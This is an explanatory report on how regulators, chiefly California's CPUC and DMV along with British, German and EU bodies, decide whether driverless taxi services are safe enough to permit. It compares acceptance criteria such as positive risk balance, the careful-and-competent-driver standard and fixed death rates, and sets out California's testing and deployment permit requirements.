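# Minimum viable quality for driverless taxis: how regulators decide that a service is safe enough to permit

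## What does "good enough" mean for a driverless taxi?

A driverless taxi carries passengers for hire with nobody in the car able or expected to drive. Software drives the car using sensors, and remote staff answer riders' questions and help vehicles that get stuck. Waymo, the best-known American operator, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

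No driverless taxi service will ever be free of crashes, so a government that allows one has to decide how well the vehicles must perform, on which roads and in what conditions, and what evidence the company must provide.

### One decision, August 2026

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records one such decision. The commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers for a fare. It already allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, on the Peninsula as far as San José, and in parts of Los Angeles. On 28 January 2026, Waymo applied to extend the service to more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads, had approved both changes in November 2025.

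Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support of Waymo's application, among them groups for blind people, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's transit operator and its taxicab committee objected. The operator feared that stopped Waymo cars would block its buses and trolleys, and gave the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 as an example. Both expected taxi drivers to lose business. On 1 May CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information about how it keeps children from riding alone and how it protects riders when something disrupts the whole service. Waymo replied two weeks later. On 14 August the staff approved the areas and the vehicle in the application, effective that day.

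The approval does not set a number for what counts as good enough. The staff left it to the DMV to assess whether the cars drive well enough, and set the protests aside as policy arguments that belonged in other proceedings. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, but California's rules do not define that phrase.

### Minimum viable quality

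Minimum viable quality is the lowest performance at which a machine-learning system, meaning software that learns its behaviour from data, may responsibly be used for one stated purpose under stated conditions. People who build products with machine learning use the term informally, and regulators use other words for the same idea.

The term "minimum viable quality" echoes "minimum viable product", but the two mean different things. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Is a Minimum Viable AI Product?* credits the older term to the technologist Frank Robinson. Eric Ries popularized it in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*, and Data Science PM quotes his definition, which is roughly the version of a new product that teaches a team the most about its customers for the least effort. Such a product can leave out most of its eventual features, while quality concerns how well the remaining features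 work. A taxi service with four streets and one pick-up point would be a very small product, but its cars would still have to stop for a child.

A benchmark score does not supply the number either. It gives the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test cases, which may not resemble real use, and it usually counts trivial and disastrous errors equally. Nika (2026), in *Building AI product sense, part 2*, recalls a speech model that scored over 90% in controlled tests but performed badly in a real home with a barking dog and a running dishwasher. The harm an error does also depends on the task. ShiftMag's *Two rules of AI business and startups that ignore them* contrasts sorting photos, where an error rate of 1% is low enough for all practical purposes, with self-driving, where even 0.01% may be too high. At that rate, software that made ten independent decisions a second would make an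 error about every 17 minutes. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the software would compute a new decision a tenth of a second later, but the error rate alone does not show how many of the rest would end in a collision.

The phrase "minimum viable quality" has no clear origin. Its earliest traceable uses date from July 2014 and concern ordinary software. In Microsoft's *Prerequisites to Data Driven Quality*, Steve Rowe recommended a post on "Minimum Viable Quality" by Ken Johnston, his colleague there, so Johnston must have used the phrase slightly earlier. At the end of that month Rowe used it himself in *The Data Driven Quality Mindset* (2014), which urged teams to drop most testing before release and fix problems as users ran into them.

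Johnston (2014), in *Data-Driven Software Testing*, described the idea as a scale of spending on tests. Teams that spend too little get frequent rollbacks and bad press. With somewhat more testing, they can release to a limited group, such as enthusiasts who have volunteered. With more still, they can release to everyone, though in stages. Beyond that, the extra money goes on tests that find no meaningful bugs. In this first sense, the phrase was an argument for testing less before release and learning more from live use.

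That argument assumes that errors do little harm and can be reversed. If a bug wipes a user's files, going back to the previous version of the program does not restore them, so Rowe wanted a different quality bar for any part of a system that could do catastrophic damage. A car crash is that kind of failure. Chinmay Jain of Waymo gave LogRocket the company's view: "Safety should not be proven first on public roads."

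In writing on AI products, "minimum viable quality" came to mean a level of performance. Invest Like the Best's *The Power of Conviction*, a podcast interview with the venture capitalist Sarah Guo, has a chapter called "Minimum Viable Quality in AI Products". Nika, who has managed AI products at Google and Meta, sets three thresholds: an acceptable bar for real users, a "delight" bar at which the feature feels magical, and a do-not-ship bar for failure rates that would destroy trust. In one of her examples, a smart speaker that identifies who is talking should not ship if it too often picks the wrong person when somebody is buying something or sending a message. She leaves the percentages blank because they depend on the product's circumstances. For example, people in a closed trial tolerate faults that would make a general release feel broken.

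For a taxi regulator, the bar that matters is the do-not-ship bar, below which a service should not be released. What volunteers will tolerate is a poor guide to where that bar should be set, because the cars also put at risk pedestrians who have not agreed to take part in a trial.

### Why the use comes first

This difficulty is older than machine-learning products. Vator (2010) asked how a start-up can build quality into a product before it knows who its customers are, if customers are the ones who judge quality. Thomas Davenport and Rudina Seseri, quoted by the AI2 Incubator, made a similar point about AI. They wrote that a system that succeeds 80% of the time on its first day is a large improvement in some uses, but that 80% might be entirely inadequate for speech recognition. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (Hawkins, 2021) provides a procedure and open-source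 software for estimating how good a predictive model must be. Before anyone builds the model, the user enters facts about how people will use it, and the program estimates the minimum performance it needs.

A short formula shows what the use contributes. Suppose a vehicle makes errors of several types, that type *i* happens *p*ᵢ times per mile, and that each one does harm *c*ᵢ on average. The expected harm per mile is then

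*H* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

A different road changes the *p*s because it presents the software with different situations. It also changes the *c*s, because the same mistake does more damage at higher speeds.

One driverless taxi service might run at up to 25 mph, by day, on city streets that the company has mapped in detail, while another might run on freeways at 65 mph at any hour and in any weather. A car that brakes hard on a dry road slows by about 7 metres per second every second. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 75 metres from 65 mph. A wet road can halve the grip, which raises the stopping distance from 65 mph to about 135 metres. The car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it is nearly seven times as great at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

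| | 25 mph, daytime, mapped streets | 65 mph freeway, all hours and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the sensors must pick up an obstacle | About 15 m | About 75 m dry, 135 m wet |
| Misses most likely to hurt someone | A pedestrian between parked cars, a cyclist at a turn | Debris or a stopped vehicle far ahead, a car that merges late |
| Braking for something that is not there | Usually a nuisance, sometimes a low-speed bump from behind | Possibly a high-speed collision from behind |
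| Stopping when the software cannot continue | A blocked lane | A stationary car in fast traffic |

Freeways and city streets require different abilities, so passing in either setting is weak evidence about the other. For example, software with excellent long-range detection could still be poor at detecting a child who steps out from behind a van.

False alarms deserve as much attention as missed hazards. The Information reported that in the industry's earlier years, cars from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, would slow or stop for roadside bushes they mistook for objects in their path. This unnecessary braking caused some accidents, even where the human driver was legally at fault. An engineer who reduces the number of missed pedestrians by making the software brake more readily may add collisions of this kind, and whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the road.

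Companies can also choose an easier use. The Information noted that Waymo concentrated on the relatively simple suburbs around Phoenix to launch first. Software teams do something similar when they make a product decline hard requests. *How Good Is Your Model, Really?* explains that stricter guardrails raise the quality score but reduce the share of users or traffic that the product can serve.

### What drives the car, and who stands behind it

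The automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a person watching the road. According to Waymo (2026), its system turns sensor data into driving decisions in real time, and a separate AI system on board checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, blocking any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Axios reports that Waymo once relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, but has since moved to fewer, larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. This choice affects what an outsider can check, because a single network may have no separate pedestrian detector for an engineer to test.

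SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the person at the wheel is the driver and must watch the road. These levels include features that Contrary Research lists as driver assistance, such as forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals, so the driver's seat cannot be empty. At level 4 the system must also cope when something goes wrong and bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Driverless taxis work at level 4, within a limited setting, while level 5 has no such limits.

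Marketing names don't reliably show a car's level of automation. ShiftMag recounts that Tesla started selling a "full self-driving" package in 2016, when its customers still had to watch the road.

The limited setting at level 4 is called the operational design domain. It consists of the places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which the automated driving system is designed to work. In California, the company must specify the domain in its application to the DMV and get new approval before adding territory. When Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides, in December 2022, its domain covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024 and San José in March 2025, and later added the areas that the CPUC opened to paying riders in August 2026. Defining the domain makes it possible to judge whether a service is "good enough",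 because the judgment then applies to specific streets and conditions.

People remain part of the service. A safety driver is a trained person who sits at the wheel during testing and can take over. The CPUC has separate requirements for paid services with and without a safety driver. The distinction makes sense because a service tested with a safety driver may have a clean record partly because the driver prevented crashes. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere advise a stuck vehicle, for example by confirming that a lane is closed or suggesting a way round, while the automated driving system keeps control of the steering and brakes. A service that relies on this help needs enough staff and a working data connection, so a judgement about its safety has to cover the operations centre as well as the car.

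### Who decides

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate its use on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for new vehicles and can order a recall when it finds a defect, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA does not approve models before sale. States license drivers, write traffic law and decide whether a car may travel with no driver at all. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate on the road and then approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. Cities have no veto, which was one of the San Diego transit operator's complaints.

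### Four things to settle

A regulator has to decide what use to permit, what to compare the service with, what evidence to require and when to withdraw permission. The August 2026 approval defines the permitted use exactly, as paid driverless rides in specified parts of California, including rides in the Ojai vehicle.

The comparator is whatever the service has to match or beat. Davenport and Seseri proposed asking how an AI product would improve on the status quo, which on the road means human drivers. A government could make that a rule by requiring a positive risk balance, meaning that the service causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The California Public Utilities Commission staff cited no crash rate for either Waymo or human drivers. The public may demand more than parity with human drivers. After a Waymo car allegedly ran over a cat in San Francisco in October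 2025, a Semafor columnist wrote that the company's cars were astonishingly good at driving compared with humans, but that this was "not even remotely good enough".

Evidence can come from simulation, test miles, crash records or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The CPUC staff worked from Waymo's written plan for protecting passengers and from the DMV's approval. The timing of the evidence also matters. *How Good Is Your Model, Really?* advises software teams to agree in advance on two bars, one that the product must clear offline before any user tries it and another that it must clear in live use before a wider release.

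Conditions for withdrawal are the events that would narrow or end the permission. Withdrawal is easier for software companies, which release to a small group first and return everyone to the last version that worked if the data look bad. A regulator can suspend a permit or shrink the operational design domain, but usually only after the harm that prompted the step has happened. Waymo's approval of August 2026 has no expiry date and sets no number of crashes that would end it, so any withdrawal would rest on the two agencies' general powers and on their judgement at the time.

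## How safe must a driverless taxi be, and compared with whom?

An acceptance criterion is a stated test, numerical or not, that a system must pass before release. Governments, companies and safety engineers have proposed several for automated driving. Some compare the vehicle with the average human driver, others compare it with a good one, and one sets a fixed rate of deaths. The choice matters because a taxi can pass one test and fail another.

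### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car engineers often define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition to ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in cars. California's DMV uses the same phrase.

The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which examines regulations on automated driving, distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, which tolerates no risk, from a relative one, which tolerates a sufficiently low risk. No service will be free of crashes, so a regulation that assumes the absolute notion leaves developers unsure what the law requires and, at worst, keeps the technology off the road.

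The main advantage of this criterion is that it deals with particular faults. If a taxi drives into flood water, a regulator can demand a repair without waiting years for crash statistics. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, accepts that this sets a useful minimum. But he points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that recalls deal with defects somebody can identify, so a car model that crashes more than others for no known reason stays on the road. He imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old, missing subtle signs of danger and relying too much on quick reactions. The roads might become more dangerous than they are now, yet regulators might find no specific defect to fix.

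The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human driving. Risk is unreasonable if its overall level, for occupants and other road users, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

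### Less harm than human drivers

BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) is an early and influential statement of the positive risk balance. It is the report of an expert panel that Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) appointed in 2016. Under its second rule, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. Under the third, technologically unavoidable risks need not prevent the introduction of these systems if the balance of risks is fundamentally positive.

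The argument for this criterion is that if a taxi would hurt fewer people than the driving it replaces, a government that refuses to permit it allows more people to be hurt.

Applying the criterion is harder, because someone has to choose which harms and which human drivers to count. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that the balance is usually stated in deaths, and recommends also counting major and minor injuries and perhaps property damage. It also warns against using a national death rate as the benchmark for a service that covers only certain roads. According to Koopman (2024), the death rate per mile varies 3.4-fold between US states. A driverless taxi could therefore have a lower death rate than the national average but a higher one than human drivers in the state where it operates.

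The age of the cars also matters. According to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, the average vehicle in the United States is more than twelve years old, and moving trips into newer conventional cars could by itself bring a significant safety benefit. A new driverless taxi may therefore be safer than the average car partly because of its brakes and airbags. Whether that should count depends on what the taxi replaces. The benefit is real if people would otherwise have travelled in twelve-year-old cars, but most of it disappears if they would have taken a two-year-old taxi with a human driver.

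### The case for releasing early

A positive risk balance sets no particular safety margin over human drivers. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that even a small margin would save many lives over time. They modelled future US road deaths in 500 scenarios, varying how quickly the cars improved, how quickly people bought them and how much people drove. Waiting for nearly perfect cars did not save more lives in the long term in any of the scenarios.

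RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven 40 years after their introduction, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't go on sale until 2040. These cars take 30 years to reach 80% of miles driven and save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

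Very little of that difference comes from the first cars sold. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. If driverless cars take over 1% of the miles and are 10% safer, they save about 40 lives a year. If they take over 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save about 29,000. Early release saves more lives in the model mainly because it brings the second situation forward.

The argument therefore depends on whether early sales speed up improvement and adoption. Kalra and Groves reasoned that the software improves with miles on the road, and that small test fleets gather those miles slowly. If a company can learn nearly as much from simulation and a limited taxi service, a government loses less by waiting. The length of the wait also matters, because a two-year delay would lead to far fewer deaths than a twenty-year one.

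RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said this had not influenced the research. The study also acknowledged that public trust could change the result, because a backlash after one crash might halt the whole industry. Kalra thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

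Two other objections concern blame and who bears the risk. Koopman argues that when a taxi hurts someone, the legal question is whether a human driver who did the same thing would have been negligent. A good average safety record does not settle that question. The totals in RAND's scenarios also do not show how much of the remaining risk falls on pedestrians, who did not choose the taxi. Under the German commission's ninth rule, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

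### A careful and competent driver

Britain compares driverless vehicles with a better-than-average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The draft principles in the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, set the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard.

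The paper explains that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The tenth draft principle applies the same standard to evidence. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the traffic rules.

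Another advantage is that examiners can observe careful driving before release. The draft focuses on behaviour such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and dealing safely with other road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, using as its reference a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* suggests the software should be able to pass a driving test without even a minor fault. The charity adds that careful drivers do more than follow the rules, for example by slowing down near a school.

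Nobody has defined the standard precisely. The government asked for views in 2025 and reports that no clear definition emerged. The government also assumes that a fleet that drives carefully will produce the outcomes the Act requires. That is plausible, but a vehicle could drive well throughout a test and still have a fault that appears once in a million miles.

The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Early trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision data become available only after a vehicle is on the road. The government also rejected a standard above "careful and competent". Industry respondents said that nobody could define or measure a higher standard, and it would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation whose wording is nearly the same as "careful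 and competent". The government expected the extra requirements to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

### What the public says it wants

The British consultation paper also summarises several attempts to find out how safe people want these vehicles to be. When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked about possible standards, every respondent agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% of respondents supported a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these percentages do not measure national opinion.

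The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. They found its wording ambiguous and tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

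A DG Cities survey found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that raising the standard above that of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. This is a reason to doubt that a 10% improvement on the average driver would satisfy many people. However, none of these results gives a regulator a numerical standard, and all come from Britain, where people have had little chance to ride in a driverless taxi.

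### A fixed rate of deaths

A footnote to the EU's 2022 regulation states that an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for the market introduction of automated driving systems. The European Commission based the figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

The figure is not a legal limit. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers and the state of the technology. It may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle presents no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, adding requirements for automated parking and leaving the footnote unchanged.

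To compare the figure with American statistics, divide it by an assumed average speed. At 30 mph,

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile,

or about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. Koopman puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the US rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The EU figure is a little over a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, because the American rate includes rural highways and drunk drivers, which a city taxi service may hardly meet.

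The assumed speed also makes a large difference. The EU figure works out to 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles at an average of 15 mph, which is realistic in a busy city, and 0.17 at 60 mph. A limit per hour therefore allows a slow taxi more deaths per mile than a fast one, even though slow driving is usually less deadly.

A fixed rate treats every company alike, does not depend on anyone's idea of a good driver, and makes the accepted level of risk public. But it is hard to check. At 30 mph, ten million hours is 300 million miles, which is more than the 200 million autonomous miles that Waymo had passed by August 2026. A new company would have to estimate its death rate from simulation and less serious crashes. A death rate also leaves out people who survive with injuries.

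### A model driver in simulated conflicts

Waymo compares its software with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON models how quickly a sober driver who is already looking at the danger would react, and how they would try to avoid a crash (Waymo, 2022). Few people drive like that all the time, so NIEON sets a higher standard than the average driver does, at least for reactions.

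*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) explains how Waymo uses such a model. Engineers choose situations where another road user does something dangerous and only an urgent manoeuvre can prevent a crash. They then compare the automated driving system with the model driver on collisions and on the risk of serious injury. The model driver's performance helps set the acceptance criterion.

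*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated vehicle entered, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. Waymo's system did better than NIEON in every simulated event. The sample is small, and Waymo's researchers did the work.

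In June 2026, Waymo presented a newer model driver, ReD, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft (Waymo, 2026). ReD uses active inference, the theory that people constantly predict what will happen next and act on those predictions. Waymo says ReD models human crash avoidance more realistically.

A driverless system can be compared with a model driver in thousands of identical situations before anyone gets hurt, which crash records don't allow. But the comparison starts when the danger appears, so it can miss a lack of caution beforehand. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, causing a minor injury. Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replied that a careful driver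 adjusts to the risks of a school drop-off before any child steps out. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies this to acceptance criteria, noting that the car may have reacted well compared with a typical driver but shown poor judgement compared with a careful one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car whose brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second.

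| | Speed when the child appears | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | 25 mph | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at about 18 mph |
| Attentive model driver | 25 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at 25 mph |
| Careful driver who had slowed down | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops just in time |

An automated driving system can outperform the model driver and still have a crash that a person with slower reactions would have avoided by approaching more slowly. Engineers could reduce this problem by giving the model driver a careful approach speed as well as a human reaction time. They would then have to decide how slowly a careful person drives past a school, so they would still need to define careful driving.

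### Why a good average may not be enough

Koopman's broader objection is that a low total can hide a serious pattern. He imagines that all American cars become automated overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses the example to argue that most people would reject the result even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

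He calls such patterns "risk hot spots". They can involve a vulnerable group, a type of traffic violation or a weakness in the software. Some cause no direct injury, as when taxis block a fire station's driveway. He argues that the industry already accepts that patterns matter when it advertises that computers do not drive drunk.

Koopman proposes several minimum requirements, including a positive risk balance, and a service must meet all of them. The vehicle should also drive as defensively as a competent professional, avoid behaviour that would count as negligent in a human driver, and follow the traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to. It should have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall, and it should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. Koopman and Widen add compliance with industry safety standards and attention to ethical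 and equity concerns.

Koopman does not require perfection. Once a vehicle meets a requirement, he writes, the possibility of further improvement on that measure is no reason to delay it. But a vehicle can fail one requirement and still reduce injuries overall. If regulators refuse a service that would halve all injuries because it raises the risk to cyclists, some people will be hurt who would otherwise have been safe. Koopman defends the refusal partly on grounds of fairness and partly because he predicts that the public would turn against the service. His thought experiments support the fairness argument better than the prediction, since they do not measure how people react to real, much smaller differences.

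The rule about groups also needs limits. If an analyst divides road users into enough groups, at least one will show an increase by chance. A regulator should therefore name the groups before seeing the results and say how large an increase it will accept.

### An invented example

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, 100 of them pedestrians, and an automated driving system making the same trips would injure 400, 120 of them pedestrians. Switching to the system would reduce total injuries by 60% but increase pedestrian injuries by 20%.

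| Criterion | Does the system pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk, with no definition | Unclear | The regulator might find a specific fault behind the pedestrian injuries |
| Absence of unreasonable risk, EU definition | Probably | The overall level of risk falls |
| Positive risk balance | Yes, on total injuries | 600 fewer people are hurt |
| British draft principles | Probably not | Principle 6 opposes a disproportionate increase in risk to any group |
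| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Unknown | The example gives neither deaths nor hours |
| NIEON | Unknown | Yearly totals do not show how the system reacts in a given conflict |
| Koopman's requirements | No | The risk to pedestrians rises |

The German commission's report could be used to argue for or against the invented system. Its second rule requires a reduction in harm, which the system achieves. But the report also suggests that software that minimises the number of victims in an unavoidable crash could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. It compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. If the same reasoning applies to licensing, the invented system fails that condition, because someone who only walks would not be safer, although someone who also takes taxis might be safer overall.

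Giving extra weight to pedestrian injuries would hardly change the result. Injuries to everyone else fall by 620, while pedestrian injuries rise by 20, so a regulator would have to count each pedestrian injury as more than 31 times as bad as any other before total harm increased. Only a separate limit on the risk to pedestrians would prevent this system from being permitted.

The regulator would also need to know whether the increase in pedestrian injuries could be due to chance. If the figures were counts from a single year, two groups with the same underlying risk would differ by 20 or more injuries about one time in five. The fall in total injuries is far too large to be due to chance. More data might show that the pedestrian injuries happened mostly after dark. The regulator could then permit the service only by day until the company had fixed the problem.

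## What must a company show California's motor vehicle department?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges driverless taxis by the absence of unreasonable risk, the least specific of the criteria above. Its rules are much more specific about how much testing a company must do and what information it must submit before the department decides. The DMV adopted the current version on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, calls it the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018.

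The rules are in two articles of Title 13 of the state's regulations. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 covers testing, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 covers deployment, which means any use of public roads outside a testing programme. A taxi company needs a deployment permit to charge for driverless rides, because members of the public may ride in test vehicles only for free.

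### From a safety driver to an empty seat

A company must first test its vehicles away from public roads, in conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain "as closely as practicable", and reasonably conclude that they are safe to operate in that domain. It can then apply to test on public roads with a safety driver. The application costs $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers, and the company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance.

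Safety drivers must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one point for traffic violations, and must not have been convicted of drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. The company must teach them the limits of its software and have them practise recovering from hazardous situations.

After 50,000 miles in autonomous mode, the company can apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. After another 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit, it can apply to deploy a driverless taxi.

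| Permit | Test miles needed first | Test miles for low-speed vehicles | How long the permit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | None on public roads | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 10,000 with a safety driver | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more under the driverless testing permit | 10,000 more under the driverless testing permit | No expiry date |

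Low-speed vehicles, such as some campus shuttles, have a top speed above 20 mph but no higher than 25 mph. For heavy trucks, a company must log 500,000 miles at each stage, some of which may come from other states.

A well-funded company can meet these minimums quickly. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. Serious crashes are too rare for a test of that length to show how often they would happen, but the test can help the company find common problems on the streets it plans to use.

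The company must drive the miles "throughout" the operational design domain. The rules do not set a share for each neighbourhood, hour or type of weather, so a company could do most of its driving in the easier parts and still meet the minimum. They also do not require the miles to come from a single version of the software. By the time the company applies, it may have replaced the version that drove most of the miles.

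A company applying to test driverless cars must submit a year of reports on crashes, system failures and hard-braking events. It must also show how remote staff will communicate with the car and its passengers, and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the vehicle. It must notify local authorities of the roads, dates and hours of the tests.

### What a deployment application contains

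#### The operational design domain

The company must identify its vehicles' operational design domain and certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It must also list common conditions, such as bad weather or certain road features, that the vehicles cannot handle reliably.

This certification concerns the car's design, but a car can still end up in conditions outside its domain. For example, fog may close in during a trip before the car can stop. The company therefore has to describe what the car would do, such as move out of the traffic lanes or continue to a place where it can stop safely.

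#### The safety case

The company must argue in its safety case that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV does not define "unreasonable risk", so the company has to decide what it must prove.

The company describes the safety case and the evidence for it in five areas:

- Functional safety concerns harm from faults, such as a brake controller that stops working.
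- Safety of the intended function concerns harm when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun.
- Artificial intelligence safety concerns risks particular to machine learning, such as a model that performs badly in situations missing from its training data.
- Cybersecurity concerns attacks on the vehicle and the systems that support it.
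- Operational safety concerns the running of the fleet, including maintenance and remote staff.

The description must also cover fourteen "core safety information elements", or explain why one does not apply:

1. The use case, including the expected fleet size and likely hazards
2. The operational design domain
3. The system's design, apart from proprietary details
4. The integration of the system into the vehicle, and any effect on the vehicle's original safety features
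5. Validation and verification testing, including how the company deals with failed tests
6. Interactions between people and the vehicle that affect safety
7. The safety management system, which is the company's way of finding and reducing risks, with examples of incidents it has dealt with
8. Fleet operations and maintenance
9. Remote operations, including the information that remote staff see and the average and maximum delay on the connection
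10. Incident response and later investigation
11. The response to a crash, including support for the people involved and data collection
12. Interactions with first responders
13. Cybersecurity that affects safety
14. Prevention of misuse by passengers and other users

The DMV requires the company to report the delay on its connection with remote staff, but says only that the description "may include" an explanation of how its testing covers dangerous situations nobody has yet identified. No element explicitly requires the company to state an acceptance criterion, so an application could describe a great deal of testing without saying what result would have kept the vehicle off the road.

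#### The past year on the road

An application for a driverless taxi also includes the number of autonomous test miles and the previous twelve months' records of collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. For collisions, the company supplies copies of the reports it sent to the federal regulator, NHTSA.

In a hard-braking event, the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The report gives the type of object that prompted the braking, which can be "no recognized object". This should help the DMV find cars that brake for things that are not there. But the requirement covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it leaves out most residential streets, where a child is more likely to run into the road.

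An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. A car that waits ten minutes and then continues on a remote assistant's advice does not seem to meet the definition, although it may delay a bus as long as an immobilised car would.

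The DMV sets no maximum for any of these events. It has to judge whether, say, four immobilisations in 50,000 miles are too many.

#### The rest of the application

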